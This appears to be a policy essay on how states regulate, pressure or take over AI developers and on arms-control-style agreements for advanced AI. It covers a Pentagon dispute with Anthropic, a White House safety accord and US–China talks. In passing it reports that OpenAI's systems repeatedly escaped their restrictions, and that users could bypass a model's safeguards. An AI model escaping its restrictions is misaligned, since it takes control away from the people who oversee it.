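The US government later tried and failed to control encryption. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let federal agencies hold the keys, and few people wanted to buy one. PGP, a free encryption program by Phil Zimmermann, spread abroad over the internet, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. American software companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors, and a federal judge ruled that the export rules violated free speech. The government lifted most of the rules in 2000.

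China's campaign against its technology companies, which began in 2020, is the best precedent for a government acting against firms that were already rich. That October, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ten days later the authorities stopped his payments and lending company, Ant Group, from selling shares to raise about $37 billion. They later made Ant restructure under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. The authorities also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects.

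Ordinary regulatory concerns explain part of the state's treatment of Ant. The company arranged a huge volume of loans while keeping very little of the default risk, which would have worried any financial regulator. But the timing suggests that Ma's defiance mattered too. The state left Ant in business without its founder in control, which fits a government worried about who held power as well as about the loans.

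Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it, as with encryption software. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which, like nuclear material, are expensive and hard to hide. Governments would therefore find it easier to control who trains new models than who uses existing ones.

### What a government can take from a company

The table lists the main instruments roughly from weak to strong.

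| Instrument | What it takes from the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Procurement** | Government revenue, if the company rejects the government's terms | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic |
| **Licensing** | The freedom to operate or release a product without permission | Private nuclear reactors after 1954 |
| **Export control** | Foreign customers | Encryption in the 1990s, AI chips now |
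| **Secrecy orders** | The right to publish, patent or sell an invention | Orders under the 1951 act |
| **Compelled production** | The choice of which customers to serve first | Orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| **Nationalisation** | Ownership and all the decisions that go with it, usually for compensation | British coal mines in 1947 |

This ranking is only approximate, since a company can profit from orders it is forced to accept, and being refused a licence can ruin it. Governments can also use a strong law for a mild purpose. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act only to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

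The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages. The government would begin by demanding information, then make some training runs and releases conditional on its approval, and then draw companies into classified work in return for priority access to chips and power. It would seriously consider seizing a company only if all this failed or a crisis came. The article names four things that could push Washington further:

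- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger;
- a major training run that officials learn about too late;
- military dependence on AI;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

By mid-2026 Washington was in the early stages of overseeing AI releases. President Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving officials access to new models before release, but did not require developers to get a licence. The government went further with Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and had Anthropic restrict access for a time because officials believed that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited. No law settled who could stop a release, so officials, cloud providers and developers seem to have improvised the decision.

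Security concerns plausibly explain the restriction, because Anthropic itself had warned that the hacking abilities of its Mythos models could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But officials published no evidence and were fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so outsiders can't rule out a less respectable motive.

### Whether governments will take over AGI

The argument that governments will take control of AGI starts from their record with earlier technologies. The United States greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, somewhat slowed the spread of missiles, and tried to do the same with encryption. It would have a stronger reason to control AGI, because a system that can invent new weapons affects the whole military balance. Politicians may be slow to see this, but security officials are employed to look for such threats, and the evidence will grow as AI improves. Once convinced,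 they can use existing laws on military exports, secrecy and industrial production. They may not need to, because a friendly visit from the intelligence services might be enough to make a company keep them informed, for fear of what could follow if it didn't.

This assumes officials have enough time. If AI went from useful to overwhelmingly powerful within months, a government might still be arguing over who was in charge. A takeover would also slow the work down. Chinese developers are only months behind, so the United States could lose its lead during a year of lawsuits, security checks and resignations.

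American law is another obstacle. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could authorise the seizure of an AI company, but the government would have to compensate the owners. Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Cairo Review adds that AI companies have contracts with cloud providers, chipmakers and energy suppliers that a new owner would have to untangle. The government depends on some of these businesses.

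A government might still take over an AI company if the company's refusals reduced the AI's value to the government more than a takeover would. As a rough example, suppose the AI would be worth 100 to the government with unrestricted use, but the company refuses a fifth of the uses the government wants, reducing its value to 80. If a takeover would end the refusals but make the AI 30% less useful because good researchers left, the AI would be worth only 70, and the government would do better to leave the company alone. The government would take over if the company refused more than 30% of the uses, or if the damage from a takeover fell below 20%, which could happen once AI did most of the research itself. The loss of talent is therefore a strong objection to a takeover now, but it may weaken just as AGI comes within reach.

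According to the Cairo Review, American developers will most likely stay private but operate like defence contractors, with security clearances, compulsory reporting and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. This seems right for the next few years, though some politicians seem to be considering more government involvement. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and Trump has shown interest in the government taking stakes in AI companies, as it already has in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would bring the government money and perhaps some influence, but not control.

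If government control left fewer AI projects, there would be fewer chances for an accident or misuse, but whoever ran the remaining projects would have more power over everyone else. Closer ties between the US government and its AI companies would also give the Chinese government more reason to treat those companies as part of the American military. The Chinese government might then strengthen ties with its own companies, as expected in a security dilemma.

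### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The hardest-fought American case began as a contract dispute. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, and it had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using the company's AI model Claude in March 2025 and in September insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

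On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Defense Department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

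On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of these laws. That law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that enforcing a contract's terms in good faith was neither. Freedom Bunker reports that she also found a free speech violation, because the department had wanted to make a public example of the company.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law. This law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble but considered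 them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her denial that the law treats "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

Both rulings still stand. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government asked the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026: *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had announced no decision by early December.

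The department's security argument has some merit. An army that relies on software has reason to worry that the supplier could change what it does, or that it will block a use the army needs in battle. But the department could have dealt with this by buying its AI elsewhere, without telling its contractors what to use. It also kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, which is odd if they were an urgent danger, although replacing them during a war would have been difficult.

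In November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". Any dissatisfied customer might make that complaint, but the government went beyond an ordinary contract dispute by using a label that it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Judge Lin's finding suggests that the department also wanted to punish criticism. Party politics explains less, since Republican presidents had nominated all three appeals judges, including the one who dissented. Competitors stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, but that does not show that they were involved.

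The case only partly fits the idea of an independent source of power. The department wanted to ensure that no private company could veto a lawful military order, as one would expect if it feared the company's independence. But it pushed Anthropic out instead of taking control of it. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. The company can still compete and sell to other parts of the federal government, however.

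The appeals ruling may matter more for other suppliers. Some researchers want developers to train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. The department claims a right only to lawful uses, so developers should be safe if their models refuse only plainly illegal orders. But a developer whose model also refused in doubtful cases could now risk being given the same label as Anthropic.

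### The White House accord and Clayton's task force

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined five other companies in signing Trump's voluntary accord on what he calls super intelligence. On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines, which The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. By the end of 2026, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these controls, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review its compliance.

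The accord is weaker than ordinary regulation, because each company hires its own auditor and breaks no law if it misses a date. Commercial interest could explain why companies signed, since a voluntary promise might persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary. That motive fits Anthropic less well than some others, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for regulation of every leading American developer. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

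On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, its other leaders are Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

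The task force told AI companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It ordered the president's science advisers to study AI risks. Michael is to build a system through which companies report break-ins and other problems, so Anthropic would report its accidents to an official who publicly calls the company a risk. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges in AI cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the effect of the department's task force as still uncertain.

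Putting an intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of its AI task force suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter, and Clayton has said so himself. But he stresses the danger from abroad, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has rejected a pause and argued that existing laws can deal with harm from AI. Promising AI companies few rules from the start suggests that the government does not fear them.

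Domestic politics probably explains much of the timing. Voters were pressing politicians to slow AI down, and OpenAI's systems had repeatedly escaped their restrictions. A task force with no new powers let Trump respond without slowing anyone down. Partisan conflict doesn't explain the timing well, because lawmakers from both parties were alarmed.

### How China steers its AI companies

Beijing could seize an AI company much more easily than Washington could, but it has less need to. It already reviews companies' data and cybersecurity, requires them to register their models, influences who gets computing power, and steers them through party officials and state-owned partners. The Cairo Review calls this state steering. After what happened to Ma, executives also have a reason to comply before anyone gives an order.

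China also has an economic reason not to go further. Its AI companies depend on young engineers, commercial customers and links to researchers abroad. A nationalised laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's chips. A 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private companies.

For military AI, by contrast, official Chinese policy gives the state the final say under the slogan "safe, reliable, controllable". The security explanation is therefore strongest for military uses, while commercial aims and ordinary regulation explain much of the rest. A one-party state has no party competition, but its leadership may still punish companies that embarrass it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which of these motives applied in a particular case, because a Chinese company that objects to a military use is unlikely to sue the government.

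### When companies gain power over the state

Influence can also run from companies to governments. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other. A company gains leverage if it can threaten to move abroad, if the economy depends on it, or if it keeps information secret. OpenAI, for example, refused to disclose the size, hardware or training data of GPT-4, which made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account. Singh and Reuel point out that governments also have strong levers, including antitrust law and control over access to electricity and chips. They admit that it is often unclear whether companies weaken states on purpose.

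Some companies already take part in decisions about their own industry. Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business first warned officials about Fable 5, and The Cairo Review predicts that cloud providers will become something like regulators, because AI developers can't train or sell their models without them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, advises Trump on AI while his company sells the chips whose export the government controls. Few industries have their main supplier so close to the president. Washington has repeatedly loosened the export controls, though that does not prove that Huang's advice was the reason.

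Rivalry with China can strengthen AI companies at home, because they can argue that any rule imposed on them would help China. The government may accept this argument because it really does fear China, or because it needs the companies' AI for its own security. French kings similarly depended on the lenders who paid for their wars.

A company's power to refuse the state depends on how many others could take its place. Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the department's choices as long as other developers were willing to supply the department. If only one company had AI good enough for the task, or if every such company insisted on the same limits, the government would have to accept those limits or compel a company to drop them. A company that pulled far ahead of its competitors would therefore gain influence over the state, but the state would also have more reason to take it over.

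A government takeover of an AI company might be slow. By the nineteenth century the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 and put its political business under a government board in 1784, but did not end its rule in India until 1858, after a major rebellion. The company had lent the government money, and some of its shareholders sat in Parliament.

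## Conditions under which states leave rivals in place

Most states tolerate foreign rivals, usually because they have no quarrel worth a war. Even a state that fears a rival can leave it in place if it is able to punish an attack, check what the rival is building, or gain more from the rival's cooperation than from its removal.

### Retaliation after a breakthrough in AI

A second-strike capability makes restraint safe without trust, because a state that can retaliate depends less on its rival's good intentions. Fearon expects nuclear retaliation to remain possible despite advances in AI. For him to be right, five things have to hold:

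- Some weapons survive a surprise attack.
- Orders to use them get through, even if the attacker has broken into the command network.
- Enough of them get past the other side's defences.
- Governments can repair a new weakness before a rival can exploit it.
- Both governments believe all this.

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. If each chance is 95%, it almost never does. AI would be more dangerous if it found a weakness that all the launchers shared, such as a flaw in the software that passes on orders, because they could all then fail at once. A state can reduce this risk by keeping different kinds of weapons with separate communications.

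Nuclear retaliation is a poor answer to limited sabotage, and few states have nuclear weapons. The largest nuclear powers have also done little so far to preserve the restraint that nuclear deterrence provides. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting in November 2026, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

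### What inspectors learn

Verification lets rivals agree to stop arming without trusting each other. Such agreements would save both sides the cost of an arms race, yet states make few of them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal where and how to attack. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned.

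In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or an arms race, or offer better terms in return for restraint. Suppose the two divide a prize worth 1 a year, which is worth 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. A war now would leave the state that might arm with 5 and the other with 13, and destroy the remaining 2. Once armed, the first state could get 15 by fighting. A year of secret work costs it 0.1. The other state would attack if there were no agreement. The model's formulas then give these requirements:

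| Chance that a year of secret work succeeds | Chance of detection needed each year | Most that inspections can add to the inspecting state's value from war |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 16% | 1.6 |
| **10%** | 39% | 1.1 |
| **20%** | 93% | 0.1 |

The middle column assumes that inspections reveal nothing else of military value. Faster arming makes both requirements stricter. Cheating becomes more tempting, so detection has to be better. Expelling the inspectors and arming openly also becomes more attractive, so the inspected state needs a larger share to stay in the agreement. That leaves less for the inspecting state, which is then more tempted to attack.

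Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible, however decisive the weapon. This depends on their assumption that a state can't make much progress between inspections. In the example, even yearly inspections that always detected secret work would fail if a year of that work had more than about a 21% chance of success. An agreement on a fast-moving technology would therefore need very frequent inspections.

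Iraq illustrates the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because the United States was trying to overthrow him, not because he had weapons to hide. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes, but that office also protected him from assassins. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for the usual explanation, that he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had weapons.

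Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Spies and newspapers could report on a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and inspectors would have had to visit the factories to check. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

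Inspection technology can ease the trade-off between verifying an arms agreement and protecting military secrets. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

### Chips, data centres and software

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology with both military and civilian uses matter most for agreements to limit it. One is how easily an outsider can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology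 is deeply integrated. Advanced AI seems to have both problems, though some parts of it more than others.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and inspectors can count the chips. But the same chip can train a medical model or a model for hacking, so an agreement would have to limit the amount of computing rather than its purpose. It would also have to cover China's growing chip industry.

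Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, so states could probably monitor a limit on their number without inspectors, as they once did with battleships. But they would need access to a data centre to find out what it is doing. Inspectors might then see the model, customers' secrets and the site's defences, and this information would help a state considering the kind of sabotage MAIM relies on.

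Something like the missile sensor might help rivals monitor each other's AI training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record the state of the model they are training. Developers would keep their own records of the training, and inspectors could check whether these matched the chips' records. Both sides would have to trust the chips and the checking equipment, and no rival states have yet used such a system.

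Software is the hardest part to verify. An agreement could restrict the training of new models, but existing ones are too easy to copy and hide for inspectors to track. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing would become less restrictive each year.

### Sharing knowledge with a rival

A state that leads in a technology could pay a laggard to stay out of the race, but money works badly for this. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once the laggard can no longer catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, suggests offering the laggard knowledge instead of money.

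In one model, two states do research that sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Each discovery is useful, and any of them may be the last one needed for transformative AI. Under the proposed bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume racing, and this threat does not weaken over time, as it would if the leader pulled further ahead.

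Whether the bargain works depends on how far behind the laggard is. If it is close behind, it may prefer to race. If it is very far behind, the leader has little to fear and may keep its discoveries to itself. In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of completing transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. The bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one discovery behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would stop sharing.

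This narrow range appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would continue its research. If discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap always prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts the bargain or gives up. If they are worth too much, no gap can prevent one. Surprisingly, the narrow range also requires the stakes of winning to be high, probably because a leader with more to lose will share even with a fairly distant rival.

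Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. The easiest way for a leader to hide a discovery is not to use it, but that gives up much of the benefit. A laggard could probably do a little secret research, but a serious effort would require hiring and equipment that others would notice.

The bargain's main weakness is that the laggard must agree to lose. A government might accept that if losing meant being poorer or less influential, but if it expected the winner to dominate it, it would want more than older discoveries in return. In the model, the laggard also cannot attack or sabotage the leader. In AI, a discovery that improves a hospital's software may also help build the next AI model. Nobody knows how to convert China's lag of several months into the model's units. The United States has mostly restricted what China gets.

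### A strong state that ties its own hands

The political scientist John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that has just won a major war has a reason to limit its own power. By joining institutions that give weaker states a say, it makes them less afraid of domination and more willing to cooperate. It also secures an order that may still favour it after its lead has shrunk. His main example is the United States after 1945, which joined NATO and new economic institutions with countries it could have coerced.

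Suppose a state will be dominant for 10 years and then an ordinary power for 20. Exploiting its lead brings it benefits worth 80 a year while it is dominant but only 30 a year afterwards, because other states have come to resent it. Restraint brings 60 a year throughout. Over the 30 years, restraint is worth 1,800 and exploitation 1,400. If the lead were permanent, however, exploitation would be worth 2,400 over the same period. A decisive lead in AI could therefore remove the leader's reason for restraint when other states most needed it.

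Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their officials. Institutions also become harder to leave as governments and companies come to depend on them. But a later government can still leave, as the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. Realists argue that fear of the Soviet Union may have held the Western alliance together more than its institutions did.

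In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for arrangements in which all members restrain one another. He considers both anarchy and an all-powerful government dangerous. His model is the early United States, whose states gave up part of their independence to a union with divided powers and a small central army. That union lasted until the Civil War, which began after member states lost confidence that it would protect their interests.

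### Three attempts at nuclear restraint

The American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy began with the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which expressed doubt that inspectors could reliably stop national programmes from turning to weapons. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Any national plant of that kind would be a violation, so nobody would have to judge its purpose. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added punishments that no great power could veto.

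Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. Each side asked the other to take the greater risk at the start. If the United States had disarmed early, it would have had to rely on a Soviet promise to accept controls, and early inspections would have revealed Soviet sites to the only country with atomic bombs. The UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. A better sequence might not have saved it, because Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme and probably wanted a bomb in any case.

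In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests required. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections of suspicious sites a year. Khrushchev would allow no more than three and suspected that the rest were for spying. The two countries and Britain then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory, but they continued testing underground.

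This result fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, but the trade-off can hardly explain why three visits were safe and seven were not. Kennedy needed the votes of suspicious senators, and weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification matters only once both sides are seriously open to an agreement. The two sides may not have been seriously open to a complete ban in 1963.

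The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated more easily on keeping the bomb from other states. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb, and Washington gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear states and promised the others help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. Its inspectors went only to countries without the bomb, so the two powers avoided the trade-off for their own arsenals. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They attribute this partly to the offer of civilian technology and the protection that allies provided.

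India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory. The treaty promised negotiations on disarmament, but it let the strongest rivals leave each other in place while denying other states the same weapons. The United States and China could find a similar arrangement for AI attractive, and other countries would have the same reason to object.

### Proposals for advanced AI

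In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at MIRI propose a verified halt under a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and track chips and their use. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since better algorithms could produce more capable AI within the limit. Inspectors would find research harder to monitor than chips, because much of it needs only a few people and modest equipment.

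A shared international project would let development continue under joint control. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure institution for building advanced AI and a ban on building it anywhere else. Members would have less reason to race because they would share the benefits. The institution resembles the authority in the Baruch Plan and would face the same problem of deciding which country gives up its own programme first.

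Other proposals rely on deterrence by several states, which would threaten anyone trying to build superintelligence with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, force. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China start such a coalition. A group is harder to ignore than one country, and it could deny the two leading states chipmaking machines and materials. But each member would prefer that others confront Washington or Beijing, and many depend on American protection or Chinese trade.

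States have been forming rival groups. According to The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, 26 countries have signed up to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, while 37 have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. The division is incomplete because Kazakhstan belongs to both and Pax Silica is not binding.

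### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and China had held their first AI dialogue of the year by 24 September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The next day they announced that the talks would continue and that they would set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the US text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI".

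Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. On 20 November, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", without giving their content or a timetable.

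Bessent added that the presidents had agreed AI should not take major military actions on its own. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers at one point to human involvement in "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

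An outsider could hardly check whether a person approved a strike or merely clicked a button. The understanding might hold anyway, because both leaders have their own reasons to keep command of their forces. But those reasons would weaken in a war where speed was an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice.

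By late November the US and Chinese governments had announced no limits on training, no inspections and no joint count of chips. They were still competing over the means of building AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An incident channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack, which is useful even between rivals with little trust, but it does not give either government a reason to slow down.

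### Who would restrain the enforcer

A body strong enough to stop the United States or China from building superintelligence might also be strong enough to dominate everyone. Hobbes accepted a similar risk when he argued that people should submit to a sovereign to escape their fear of one another. John Locke replied in 1689 that this was like avoiding polecats and foxes but feeling safe with lions. The objection is especially serious for a single international project, because whoever controlled it would have the only advanced AI, and no competitor could resist them.

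Deudney would divide the powers. One body might inspect, another might decide whether a state had broken the rules, and the members themselves might impose penalties. Suppose five members have 20 units of power each and the inspectors have none. If one member broke the rules, the other four could overwhelm it, but the inspectors could not seize control. However, the members may not act. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members of the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil.

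The inspectors could also report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman note that this would in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security. But each state would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and to keep out spies, which the UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to do.

Locke's objection applies less to a verified halt than to a joint project, because the halt's enforcers would not need to own the most powerful AI. They would still know an unusual amount about the world's computing and be able to close laboratories, so members would need a way to replace them and appeal against their decisions. Neither inspectors nor sanctions could quickly stop a nuclear-armed member that broke the agreement, so the largest powers would keep to it only as long as they preferred it to racing.
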